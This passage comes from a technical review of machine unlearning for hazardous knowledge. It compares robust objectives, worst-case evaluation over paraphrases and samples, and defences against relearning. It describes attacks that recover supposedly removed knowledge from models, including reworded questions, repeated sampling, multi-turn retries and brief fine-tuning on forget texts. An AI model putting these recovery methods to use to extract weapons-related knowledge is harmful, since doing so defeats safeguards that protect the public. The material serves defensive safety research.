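Graded scores still reflect luck, however, and a tail measure selects the luckiest results. Suppose a model with no relevant knowledge always assigns a probability of 0.7 to one option, chosen at random, and 0.1 to each of the others. The right option gets 0.25 on average, but it gets 0.7 on a quarter of the questions, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.7. Averaging over all 24 orders of the options would bring this back to 0.25 if the model's choice depends on their position, but not if it depends on the wording.

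O'Brien and colleagues released both their filtered and unfiltered models, which makes a better check possible. A developer could apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model, then subtract the filtered model's score from the result on each question. A large positive difference would suggest that some knowledge survived unlearning, since the effects of shortcuts and general science would largely cancel out. Some of the difference would still be due to luck, because the two models guess differently.

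### Subject areas as groups

Li and colleagues sort the questions into 22 subject areas, such as virology, viral vectors and reconnaissance for cyberattacks. Judging models by their worst area instead of their average can change their ranking, even when each answer is only right or wrong. Suppose the six biology areas were equally large. One model gets 30% in every area, and another gets 26% in five of them and 45% in the sixth. The second model has the lower, and so better, average of 29.2%, but a developer who used group DRO would prefer the first because its worst score is 30% rather than 45%.

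The smallest areas have too few questions for a reliable worst-case score. Areas range from 15 questions to more than 300, and a model that only guesses has about a 15% chance of getting at least 6 of 15 right. That is a score of 40%, which would be practically impossible by chance with 300 questions. The worst area, meaning the one of the 22 with the highest score, is therefore likely to be a small one where the model made lucky guesses. Merging small areas would help, as would reporting a confidence interval for each area.

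The forget texts come in two collections, biology and cybersecurity, and RMU already alternates between them. Training on finer groups would require sorting the texts by subject, and the biology collection alone has 24,453 documents. A language model could do the sorting. But an average over thousands of texts on one subject can still hide a single intact text, just as the overall average can.

### Severity weights

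None of the weights discussed so far depend on how dangerous the information is. The forget losses measure only how well a model remembers an answer, and Koh and colleagues rescale their token weights so that every answer keeps the same total weight. A harmless name and a critical quantity can therefore get the same weight. A fact may also be hard to unlearn because thousands of web pages repeat it. Anyone can look up such a fact, so removing it from the model protects nobody.

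Severity has to come from people. Let vᵢ be the weight that experts give to item i, with the weights adding to 1. One way to use them is as the starting point for DRO in place of equal weights. The penalty then becomes β × sum of qᵢ log(qᵢ/vᵢ), and the derivation from the opening section gives

qᵢ proportional to vᵢ × exp(fᵢ/β)

The matching version of CVaR averages over the worst fraction α of the total severity instead of the worst fraction α of the items. Another option is to multiply each loss by its severity and take the highest product.

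Using severities to set the starting weights and using them to multiply the losses can lead to opposite choices. Suppose a nearly harmless item has a residual of 0.95 and an item a hundred times as severe has a residual of 0.20. If severities only set the starting weights, a low enough temperature still moves nearly all the weight to the nearly harmless item, because its loss is higher. If they multiply the losses, the products are 0.95 and 20, and training concentrates on the more severe item. Multiplying seems better for hazards, because the product measures the harm that a surviving item could do.

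WMDP's questions have no severity ratings. Li and colleagues place them all in a middle band between general knowledge and direct hazards. The closest thing to a severity test is their private set of 122 sensitive questions. Zephyr did about as well on these as on the public biology questions before and after RMU, so RMU's effect carries over to more hazardous knowledge on average. However, Zephyr's 31% on the private set after RMU is also the score expected from a model that kept ten answers fully intact and guessed the rest.

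Collecting ratings would be slow, and experts would disagree about some items. A public list would also show attackers which items matter most. A developer would therefore probably have to keep the list private, which would make results harder for others to check.

### One item or all of them

Even good severity weights treat harm as a sum over separate items, whereas a real project may need several at once. The ten-item example from the opening section shows how much this matters. Model A has a residual of 0.20 on every item, and model B has 0.05 on nine items and 0.95 on the tenth. Let rᵢ be the chance that the user gets a working answer on item i, independently of the other items. Then

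chance of success if any one item is enough = 1 − (1 − r₁) × … × (1 − rₙ)

chance of success if all are needed = r₁ × … × rₙ

The table adds some cases in between. In the last three rows, the user may also find items in other places, such as textbooks.

| What the user needs | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one item | 0.89 | 0.97 | A |
| Both items in any of five pairs | 0.18 | 0.06 | B |
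| All five items in either half | 0.0006 | 0.000006 | B |
| All ten items | 1 in 10 million | 2 in a trillion | B |
| All ten, each with a 50% chance of finding it elsewhere | 0.006 | 0.003 | B |
| All ten, each with a 90% chance of finding it elsewhere | 0.43 | 0.41 | B, barely |
| All ten, nine of them public and the hard one not | 0.20 | 0.95 | A |

The tail matters most in the top and bottom rows. If the user needs at least two items that only the model can supply, B is safer even though it still has one intact item. B's advantage shrinks as other sources improve.

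The formulas also show how strongly an objective should favour the tail. If any item is enough, a small reduction in rᵢ lowers the chance of success in proportion to 1/(1 − rᵢ). For model B, this is 20 for the intact item and 1.05 for each of the others, so the intact item should get 19 times as much weight as each other item. KL-based DRO gives that ratio at a temperature of about β = 0.31. Using the maximum is too extreme even in this case, because it ignores the other nine items.

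If harm requires all the items, the effect of a small reduction is proportional to 1/rᵢ, and the ratio of 19 reverses to favour the items that are already nearly gone. Minimizing the product of the rᵢ is the same as minimizing the sum of their logarithms. When rᵢ is the probability of the answer, that sum is the gradient-ascent objective, apart from a constant factor. Gradient ascent tends to keep lowering the probability of one answer while leaving others intact, which is appropriate if harm requires all the answers but a defect if a single answer can do harm.

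Many of WMDP's subject areas follow the stages of an attack. Group DRO focuses on removing knowledge of the stage where the model scores highest. But a user who needs help with every stage, and has no other source, fails at the stage where the model scores lowest. Removing more knowledge of that stage could protect people more than evening out the scores.

Li and colleagues describe both kinds of case. They argue that a cyberweapon needs several components, so removing knowledge of some of them reduces the danger. They also warn that some biological knowledge can get a user past a bottleneck, which resembles the bottom row of the table. They note that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of a project. The case for a worst-case objective is therefore strongest for bottleneck items. Only an expert can recognise these items, and they cannot be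 identified from forget losses.

### Harmless facts that combine

These calculations all assume that the dangerous items are on the list. Barez and colleagues object that a model may combine pieces of information that each look harmless. Suppose a hazard follows from three ordinary facts and the model recalls each with probability 0.95. If it can also put them together, it reaches the hazard 86% of the time, even if training has removed every text that states the hazard outright. A developer could not list the dangerous combinations in advance, since a thousand facts contain 166 million sets of three.

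The objection applies to average objectives too, but the problem wastes more training under a worst-case objective. If the model can work out a listed item from facts in the retain set, that item may stay in the tail however much training targets it, and it will keep taking weight from items that training could remove. A developer could treat such an item as a warning and look for the facts that support it, though removing those facts could harm legitimate users.

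The missing facts can also come from outside the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the answers, the models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but all of their defences failed when they combined such passages with further training. A user with a search tool may need the model only to combine the retrieved facts, and no weighting of forget texts will remove that ability.

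### Controlling outputs by risk

If hazards can arise from harmless parts, a developer might judge the model by what it produces rather than by what it knows. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue for this in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*. They would use two guarantees in place of the comparison with a retrained model, which can itself produce unwanted output. A grader scores each output, which passes if its score reaches a threshold. The developer then certifies, for example, that at least 95% of outputs pass on retain inputs and that at least 90% fail on forget inputs.

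The definition uses the same grader for both conditions, so it works best when the grader measures correctness. The model should then be right about ordinary chemistry and wrong about weapons. Alkhatib and colleagues also propose graders for toxicity or leaked private data, but if harmless outputs pass, the second condition requires most outputs on forget inputs to be harmful. A developer who wanted to grade harm would have to require low harm on both sets and test usefulness separately.

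Grading outputs answers part of the objection from Barez and colleagues. An input can be a request for help with a whole project, and the grader can judge whether the answer would work, whatever facts the model used. The grader can also account for severity by setting a stricter threshold for graver subjects. Someone still has to specify all this in advance, but Alkhatib and colleagues see an advantage in making the choice of harm explicit.

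But the guarantee is an average over the forget inputs, so a model that always fails on nine-tenths of them and always answers the rest correctly satisfies the 90% condition. Because each output either passes or fails, switching to CVaR only sets a stricter limit on the average. To ensure that no tenth of the inputs has a success rate above 10%, the overall success rate must be at most 1%. A multiple-choice test cannot show this, since guessing gives 25%, but a test with open answers can. If a developer draws 299 forget inputs at random and the model answers none of them correctly, the success rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Even then, a request that makes up one in a thousand forget inputs could succeed every time.

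The calculation also assumes that users ask the kinds of questions the developer sampled. Alkhatib and colleagues concede that people who deliberately probe for forgotten knowledge break this assumption, and they point to statistical methods that allow for a limited shift between test and use. A reweighting limit such as CVaR's does this, but only for users who concentrate on a fixed fraction of the inputs. No such limit covers someone who knows which single request still works, unless the developer also tests each dangerous request separately.

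## Testing the worst answer over many phrasings and samples

A developer who tests every dangerous request only once can still miss remaining knowledge. A model may fail on one wording of a question but answer another correctly. It also normally picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so the same wording can produce both wrong and right answers. Two evaluations from 2025 take the worst case over many answers to each question, then average over the questions. Both report much more remaining knowledge than standard tests do, though extra attempts also give a model more chances to guess right.

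### One right answer in any phrasing

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, count a fact as known if the model gets it right in any of several versions of the question. If Iᵢⱼ is 1 when the answer to version j of question i is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

worst-case forget accuracy = mean over questions i of (maximum over versions j of Iᵢⱼ)

Adding a version can raise this score but never lower it.

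Their data set, Less Prominent Facts (LPF), has 100 questions to forget and 500 to retain. The questions cover five events, such as the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, and related topics. The answers are names, dates and places, which are hard to guess, whereas many TOFU questions need only a yes or no. Three small language models wrote 15 paraphrases of each forget question. The researchers asked each paraphrase on its own and again after three question-answer pairs from the retain set, which encourage the model to answer. That makes about 30 answers per question.

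Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether each answer is right. It replaces ROUGE-L, a common measure of overlap in wording, which gives "The capital of France is Marseille" a score of 0.83 against the correct sentence about Paris. Six people reviewed 360 of the judge's verdicts and were unanimous on 96.7% of them. The reviewers could see each verdict, and the figure measures their agreement with each other rather than the judge's accuracy. Using a newer Gemini model as the judge changed the scores by at most one point.

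On LPF, single questions understated forget accuracy most for RMU, the method published with WMDP. The paper gives the gap as 43%, which almost certainly means percentage points, because similar figures in the paper for RWKU, the benchmark about public figures, match point differences in its results. The RMU model in this comparison had trained for only five epochs without paraphrases.

The next table gives results on RWKU, where Singh and colleagues used nine paraphrases. DPO is the training method from which NPO derives.

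| Forget accuracy on RWKU (%), one question / worst case | Direct questions | Fill in the blank |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.1 / 78.6 | 58.4 / 91.0 |
| Gradient ascent, low learning rate | 40.5 / 68.7 | 44.0 / 73.3 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.0 / 22.1 | 4.8 / 22.3 |
| DPO | 28.2 / 42.0 | 31.9 / 48.2 |
| NPO | 24.4 / 50.4 | 33.7 / 55.4 |

Gradient ascent with a retain loss seemed to remove all the facts when tested with direct questions, but other versions of the questions drew out 22% of them. The original model's score also rises when more versions are tried, so part of each increase is unrelated to unlearning. On direct questions, NPO keeps 40% of the original model's score with one question and 64% in the worst case, so testing with a single question overstated its forgetting. On fill-in-the-blank questions, it keeps 58% and 61%, so most of the 22-point increase there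 comes from the extra attempts.

The worst case also changes some rankings. On direct questions, NPO beats DPO when tested with one question but loses to it in the worst case. Replacing ROUGE with the judge's worst-case score moves JensUn, Singh and colleagues' own method, from second place to first. Lower is better on both measures. JensUn has a ROUGE score of 1.8, against 1.6 for gradient ascent with a retain loss, but its worst-case accuracy is 6.1%, against 22.1%. Most other ranks stay the same.

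### JensUn and its zero

JensUn trains the model to answer forget questions with a fixed refusal, "No idea", and to keep its original predictions on the retain set. Both losses use the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares two distributions P and Q with their average M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

This never exceeds log 2, whereas the KL divergence has no upper limit. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the next token of the refusal. The absolute gradients with respect to the model's raw token scores then add up to

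KL loss: 2(1 − q)

JSD loss: q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q)

At q = 0.001, these are about 2.0 and 0.007. The KL loss therefore changes the model abruptly at the start, when the retain loss has no gradient because the model's predictions still match the original ones. JSD changes the model more gradually at first, and Singh and colleagues say this is why it damages general ability less.

The same property would make JSD work poorly with CVaR or KL-based DRO, which give more weight to examples with high loss. The forget loss is highest where a refusal is least likely, but its gradient nearly vanishes there, so the extra weight would hardly change the model's responses to those examples.

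The table shows the results on LPF for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The win rate compares the unlearned model's answers to general requests with the original model's, and 0.5 means equal quality.

| Method | Worst-case forget accuracy (%) | Average retain accuracy (%) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76 | 60.1 | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 2 | 46.8 | 0.22 |
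| NPO | 6 | 44.8 | 0.27 |
| SimNPO | 32 | 50.4 | 0.10 |
| RMU | 12 | 59.1 | 0.37 |
| JensUn | 0 | 56.0 | 0.48 |

JensUn refused or broke down on 4.2% of related questions it should have answered, and on 9% of those close to the Cod Wars, one of the forgotten topics. On RWKU, it left 6.1% of the facts recoverable by direct questions and 16.3% by fill-in-the-blank questions, while accuracy on related facts fell from about 60% to about 42%. The forgetting mostly lasted through further training on unrelated facts. After a longer unlearning run on LPF, this training brought JensUn's worst-case accuracy to only 3%, compared with 48% for gradient ascent with a retain loss.

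The zero on LPF applies only to the phrasings in the test, and Singh and colleagues chose training settings partly by scores on those phrasings. Adding fill-in-the-blank questions and hints raised no method's score by more than one point, so the set seemed broad enough. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, used more types of question. The JensUn model then revealed 24% of the facts about both the Salem trials and the Challenger disaster, and produced a lot of gibberish. Differences in training may explain part of this. But for a single model trained by gradient ascent with a retain loss, adding one type of question raised the Salem score from 8% to 76%. Forget quality on TOFU can miss such failures too. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), a SimNPO model with a forget quality of 0.999 gave an author's exact birthplace in reply to a reworded question.

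### The most revealing of k answers

Leak@k keeps the wording fixed and varies the random choice of tokens. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, define it for one question as

leak@k = expected value of max(S₁, …, Sₖ)

where Sⱼ scores how much the j-th independent answer reveals, from 0 to 1. If each answer either reveals the fact or doesn't, and does so with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

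One could estimate leak@k by drawing k answers and taking the highest score, but the result would vary a lot. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead draw n = 200 answers, count the number c that leak, and calculate

estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of all sets of k answers that contain no leak. The answers in each set are independent, so the fraction averages (1 − p)ᵏ over repeated tests and the estimate is unbiased. For graded scores, they apply the formula at every threshold from 0 to 1 and integrate the results.

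With two leaks in 200 answers, the estimate of leak@128 is 1 − (72 × 71)/(200 × 199), or 0.87. Putting the observed rate of 1% into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives 0.72 instead, and this method's estimates are too low on average, like the batch estimate of CVaR. The first estimate is unbiased but unreliable for a single question. If p is 1%, there is a 13% chance that none of the 200 answers contains a leak, which makes the estimate zero. The average over many questions varies much less. In 25 repeats on one model with 400 TOFU questions, the standard deviation of leak@128 was 0.007.

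The next table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained to forget a tenth of TOFU. A separate language model checks whether each answer implies the correct one. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that sets priorities between forgetting and retention, and RULE is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method.

| Leak@k on TOFU | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
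| Retrained model | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

Most benchmarks instead take the most likely token at every step, which yields one fixed answer per question. NPO's fixed answers leaked on 19% of the questions, close to the 20.5% average over random samples. But on the 81% of questions where the fixed answer was safe, a randomly sampled answer still leaked 10.7% of the time. The effect of extra samples also depends on the sampling settings. When Reisizadeh and colleagues restricted the model to its most likely tokens, leakage on TOFU hardly rose with k.

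### Guesses that count as leaks

The retrained model was never trained on the forgotten authors, so its score of 0.622 at k = 128 must come from lucky guesses and errors by the scoring model. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. NPO supports this, scoring 12 points above the retrained model at k = 128, but BLUR-NPO scores below the retrained model at every k they report. The scoring model may also reject correct answers, since the original model was trained on all of them and still scores only 0.288 with one sample.

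Guessing also affects scores on questions about the real news articles in MUSE. One question asks how much data a group of hackers stole. A retrained model that had never seen the article gave the correct figure, 100 gigabytes, in at least one of 128 answers. NPO's leak@128 on MUSE News is 0.94 and the original model's is 0.97, but both are hard to interpret without the retrained model's score.

When a model gets many tries at a multiple-choice question, it is likely to be right at least once by chance. A model that picks one of four options at random gets at least one right answer in eight tries 90% of the time. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the scores with chance. Pan and Wang told models when their first answer to a WMDP biology question was wrong, removed that option and let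 them choose again. A guesser would be right within two tries 50% of the time. Models trained with versions of gradient ascent and NPO, which had all scored near 25% on the first try, reached between 63% and 76%, so a good deal of their knowledge had survived. The two RMU models reached 54% and 56%. However, when the rejected option stayed available, RMU models usually repeated it, which suggests that they had become unresponsive.

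A high leak@k also matters less if the user cannot recognise the right answer. If a model reveals a fact in 1% of its answers, about two of every 200 answers will be correct. A user who can check each answer quickly, for instance by running code, can find those two, but one who needs a long experiment for each check gains far less. A fact that appears in 30% of answers, more often than any other answer, is much easier to pick out.

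### Query budgets and judge errors

A worst case over samples is meaningful only if the number of attempts is stated, because a model will give almost any answer if sampled enough times. The table gives the chance that an event happens at least once, assuming the answers are independent.

| Chance per answer | 15 answers | 200 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.79 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
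| 1% | 0.14 | 0.87 | over 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.015 | 0.18 | over 0.99 |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 | 0.02 | 0.63 |

If a model has a 1% chance of revealing a fact in each answer, the fact will look forgotten in most tests with 15 answers and remembered in most tests with 200. A useful testing budget specifies the number of phrasings, the samples per phrasing and the sampling settings. Its right size depends on whom the developer wants to stop. A person typing questions might try 20 times, while a program could try thousands of times unless the developer limits its access.

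The same table applies to a judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as leaks, it flags 14% of fully forgotten facts over 15 phrasings and 87% over 200 samples. To keep the 200-sample figure below 5%, the judge must wrongly flag fewer than one in about 3,900 harmless answers. These figures assume independent errors. A judge that always misreads the same few questions would wrongly flag only those, however many phrasings the test includes. Missed leaks do less harm, because a model that knows a fact well usually reveals it several times.

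RMU's worst-case accuracy of 12% on LPF is sensitive to errors by the judge. With 30 answers per question, a judge that wrongly flagged just 0.43% of answers would produce 12% even if RMU had removed every fact. The newer judge gave a similar score of 13%, so random errors are an unlikely explanation, but both judges could make the same mistakes. JensUn scored zero, with no false alarms in about 3,000 answers, which shows that the judge can recognise a refusal, but plausible wrong answers are harder to judge. A developer can catch most false alarms by having a person read the flagged answers. For 100 forgotten facts with 15 phrasings each, a 1% error rate would mean only about 15 answers to read.

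Finding no leaks at all also leaves room for doubt. If p is the chance of a leak per answer, n independent answers contain none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If none of 200 sampled answers leaks a fact, the 95% upper confidence limit on its leak rate is 1.5%. At that rate, another 200 answers would contain at least one leak 95% of the time, so a clean test is weak evidence that a user who makes as many attempts as the developer won't find a leak. For the limits to hold for 100 facts at once, each fact needs a stricter confidence level, which raises its limit to 3.7%.

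*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) uses a general version of this bound that also allows for observed leaks. The paper applies it to a Llama model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to unlearn Harry Potter. The model's fixed answers suggested that the unlearning had worked, but the upper bound on leakage was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The bound covers only the exact questions in the test. Counting paraphrases as trials would not extend it to new wordings, because 15 paraphrases from three language models are not a random sample of what users will ask.

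A developer who does have a random sample of users' queries may be able to forecast rare failures from a smaller test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query produces a harmful output. Let Q(n) be the level of this probability that one query in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory suggests that −log(−log Q(n)) eventually rises in a straight line with log n, so they fit a line to the ten riskiest queries and extend it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. However, the Claude models they tested had not undergone unlearning, and the method assumes that later queries resemble the earlier ones.

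### Even and concentrated leaks

Taking the worst answer to each question does not make the overall score sensitive to the fact the model has forgotten least. Suppose model E reveals each of ten facts with probability 0.05 per answer, while model F reveals one fact with probability 0.5 and never reveals the others. Both have a leak@1 of 0.05. At k = 20, E scores 0.64, because each fact will probably appear at least once, and F scores 0.10. CVaR at α = 0.1, applied to the probabilities per answer, gives the opposite ranking, with 0.05 for E and 0.5 for F.

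This happens because 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ rises steeply at first and then levels off. Once a fact is nearly certain to appear within k answers, making it easier to extract adds almost nothing to the average. Worst-case forget accuracy over paraphrases has a similar weakness, since it counts a fact the same whether one phrasing reveals it or all of them do. DRO objectives, by contrast, add weight to an example as its loss grows.

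A developer who worries about single hazards should therefore look at leak@k for each fact, not only the average. Luck will inflate the highest values. If 400 facts all had a true leak rate of 1% and were tested with 200 answers each, the worst would probably leak about seven times, for an apparent rate of 3.5%. Drawing new samples for the facts that looked worst would correct this.

### Training on the leaks

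The RULE method turns leaked answers into training data. After an initial round of unlearning on TOFU, it draws 20 answers to each forget question, adds those that reveal the fact to the forget set, and trains for five more epochs. In the same way, it expands the retain set with correct answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues repeat this three times, for a total time of about two hours.

If the method keeps duplicate answers, it also reweights the questions. A question that leaks in all 20 answers has 21 entries in the forget set, while one that never leaks has one. This resembles DRO, except that the weights depend on how often the sampled answers leak instead of on the probability of one reference answer. But 20 samples miss most rare leaks. A fact that leaks in 1% of answers has an 18% chance of appearing in one round, and a 45% chance of appearing in three rounds if the rate stays the same.

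RULE's leak@128 of 0.041 on TOFU is impressive, and its retain score of 0.397 is slightly above the original model's 0.369. However, RULE was trained on the test questions, and its training leaks were selected with the same scoring model that the test used. On MUSE, where the training and test questions did not overlap, it improved on BLUR-NPO by much less, from 0.79 to 0.68, and the retain score fell from 0.24 to 0.20. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, but a smaller gain on MUSE is what we would expect if some of the gain on TOFU came from fitting the test. RULE's leak@128 on TOFU is also far below the retrained model's, so RULE over-forgets if the goal is to match that model.

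Training against a symptom of leakage, such as varied answers, can fail to reduce leakage at all. Scholten and colleagues add a term to NPO that makes answers to forget questions less varied, so that random sampling reveals less. This helps only if the remaining answer is wrong. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' test, the modified version had a leak@128 of 0.764, slightly worse than plain NPO at 0.745.

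Using the worst phrasings or samples in training is reasonable because they reveal what knowledge remains in the model. But once they influence training, a good score on them no longer shows that the knowledge is gone, because the model may have learned to avoid only those questions or to phrase its answers in ways the judge misses. Singh and colleagues had different language models write the training and test paraphrases to keep them separate, but gave those models the same instructions. The higher scores in their group's follow-up are a reason to hold back whole types of question, and a different judge, until training and tuning are finished. If the developer then retrains the model to fix a failure, the next test needs new types of question.

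## Unlearning against the worst small change to the weights

A model that fails every version of a question may still hold the answer in its weights. Anyone who can download the weights can train the model further, and a little training may bring the answer back, which researchers call relearning. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this on Zephyr-7B in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*. After unlearning with NPO, the model got 26% of WMDP's biology questions right, about the rate expected from guessing. Training it for one pass through 20, 40 or 60 of the forget texts raised its accuracy to 43%, 61% and 63% respectively, the last almost its original level.

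The objectives discussed so far (the mean, CVaR and the maximum) all measure the forget losses at the model's current weights. Even if the worst of those losses is close to zero, it may be high again after a few training steps, and none of these objectives would have detected that risk.

### The worst step of a given length

Fan and colleagues therefore minimize the forget loss at the worst weights near the current ones:

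minimize over θ: [maximum of f(θ + δ) over all δ with |δ| ≤ ρ] + λ × retain loss at θ

Here f is the mean forget loss, δ is a change to the weights, and |δ| is its length. In this section ρ is the maximum length allowed for δ, not the radius of a KL ball. The inner maximum represents an attacker who changes the weights to restore the knowledge.

An exact search for the worst δ would be slow, but for a short step the loss is nearly linear. If g is the gradient of f at θ, then f(θ + δ) ≈ f(θ) + δ·g. The product δ·g is largest when δ points along g and has the full length ρ, so

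worst δ ≈ ρ g/|g|

worst loss ≈ f(θ) + ρ|g|

The method is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which other researchers developed to make models generalize better. Each update computes the forget gradient g, moves the weights by the worst δ, computes the forget gradient again there, and applies this second gradient at the original weights along with the retain gradient. The second gradient is approximately g + ρHg/|g|, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f. The extra term is the gradient of ρ|g|, so training moves toward flat regions of the forget loss without computing H.

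Suppose one model has a forget loss of 0.10 and a slope |g| of 50, while another has a loss of 0.15 and a slope of 5. With ρ = 0.01, the worst nearby losses are 0.60 and 0.20, so the second model is better under SAM's objective even though its loss at its current weights is higher.

The attacker's loss can be steep even where the forget loss is flat. NPO's gradient includes a factor that shrinks as the model forgets, but the gradient of the ordinary training loss, which an attacker minimizes, does not. When the factor is 0.02, a slope of 1 in the NPO loss corresponds to a slope of 50 in the attacker's.

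The value ρ = 0.01, which Fan and colleagues used, is also tiny compared with the weight changes in a real attack. Adam's first update moves almost every parameter by about the learning rate. For 7 billion parameters and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the length of that update is 10⁻⁵ × √(7 × 10⁹), or about 0.84, which is more than 80 times ρ. The objective therefore does not guarantee protection against even one such update. It can help only if the flat region extends far beyond ρ.

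### Results against short attacks

Fan and colleagues report unlearning effectiveness, which is 1 minus the accuracy on WMDP biology. Random guessing scores 0.75 and the original Zephyr model about 0.36. They average the relearning results over five random choices of forget texts.

| Unlearning effectiveness | Before relearning | 20 texts, 1 epoch | 60 texts, 1 epoch | 20 texts, 3 epochs | MMLU accuracy |
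|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| NPO + SAM | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| NPO + random perturbations | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| NPO + weight averaging | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| The same + SAM | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| RMU | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
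| RMU + SAM | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

SAM helped every method, but training on 60 texts still undid most of the unlearning. For NPO with SAM, this training raised accuracy to 55%, restoring 29 of the 38 points that unlearning had removed. Repeated training on the same 20 texts restored only 15 points, compared with 37 for plain NPO.

The comparison with random perturbations suggests that the worst direction matters. The slope has no first-order effect when averaged over random changes to the weights, because steps up and down the slope cancel out. After three epochs, random perturbations had preserved little more of the unlearning than plain NPO, although after 60 texts they were only four points behind SAM. RMU benefited least. Fan and colleagues say it is weak because it changes only three layers, while an attacker can train all of them.

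SAM slowed relearning less on MUSE, which uses news articles and Harry Potter novels. The scores measure overlap with the correct text, so lower is better.

| MUSE forget set, before / after relearning | NPO | NPO + SAM | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, word-for-word recall | 0.0 / 56.6 | 0.0 / 51.5 | 58.3 |
| News, questions | 43.9 / 57.6 | 42.3 / 54.7 | 62.9 |
| Books, word-for-word recall | 0.0 / 67.5 | 0.0 / 58.4 | 99.6 |
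| Books, questions | 0.0 / 45.3 | 0.0 / 38.3 | 58.3 |

On News, relearning raised the NPO model's word-for-word recall from zero to nearly its original level, and with SAM it was only five points lower. On Books, unlearning with either method also roughly halved the score on retained material, from 67.0 to about 35. Raising ρ to 0.1 reduced recall of the novels after relearning to 53.0, but it also reduced the retained score to 23.9. Fan and colleagues write that such a large ρ keeps the model from forgetting effectively, but in their results recall before relearning was still zero, and the damage was to the model's other knowledge.

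### Worst examples and worst weights

DRO and SAM both contain an inner maximum, but over different things:

DRO: maximum over q of q₁f₁(θ) + … + qₙfₙ(θ)

SAM: maximum over δ of [f₁(θ + δ) + … + fₙ(θ + δ)]/n

DRO uses the worst weighting of the examples at the model's current weights, while SAM perturbs the model's weights but counts all examples equally. Each can therefore miss a hazard that the other would catch, and both can miss the same one. Suppose a forget set has 100 examples, all with a forget loss of 0.05. The loss is flat for 99 of them but has a slope of 50 for the last. DRO weights the examples equally because their losses are equal. SAM uses the mean slope of 0.5, so at ρ = 0.01 it adds a penalty of only 0.005, although the worst step would raise the last example's loss by 0.5.

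Fan and colleagues' printed algorithm differs slightly from their formula. It draws one forget example at a time and finds the worst δ for that example alone, so the gradients of different examples cannot cancel. Over the whole run, training still averages the penalties, and the fragile example in this case adds the same 0.005.

An objective that guards against both would be

minimize over θ: [maximum over δ and q of q₁f₁(θ + δ) + … + qₙfₙ(θ + δ)] + λ × retain loss at θ

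With a price β on uneven weights, as in KL-based DRO, the maximum over q turns the sum into β × log(mean of exp(fᵢ(θ + δ)/β)). The gradient of that expression at δ = 0 is the weighted sum of the examples' gradients gᵢ, so to first order the worst loss is

β × log(mean of exp(fᵢ/β)) + ρ × |q₁g₁ + … + qₙgₙ|

This shortcut has a flaw. The weights come from the current losses, so an example that looks forgotten but would return quickly has little say in the direction of the step. If q may put all its weight on one example, the two maxima can be taken together, which gives

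maximum over i of (fᵢ + ρ|gᵢ|)

This score ranks each example by how much a short attack aimed at it could restore. The fragile example above scores 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, so it ranks above an example with a loss of 0.30 and a slope of 5, which scores 0.35. Computing the score requires a separate gradient for every example.

Fan and colleagues did not test such a combination. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, BECON, which takes a small training step on a batch of harmful texts, as an attacker would, and penalizes the resulting fall in the ordinary training loss. Texts whose loss changes more get more weight, in proportion to exp(change/τ) for a constant τ. A text's weight therefore depends on how easily training changes its loss, not on how well the model remembers it now.

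In the WMDP experiment, this weighting was mild, with τ = 1 and four texts per batch. If one text's loss changes by 0.5 and the other three losses do not, that text gets 35% of the weight instead of 25%. The paper's pseudocode omits this weighting.

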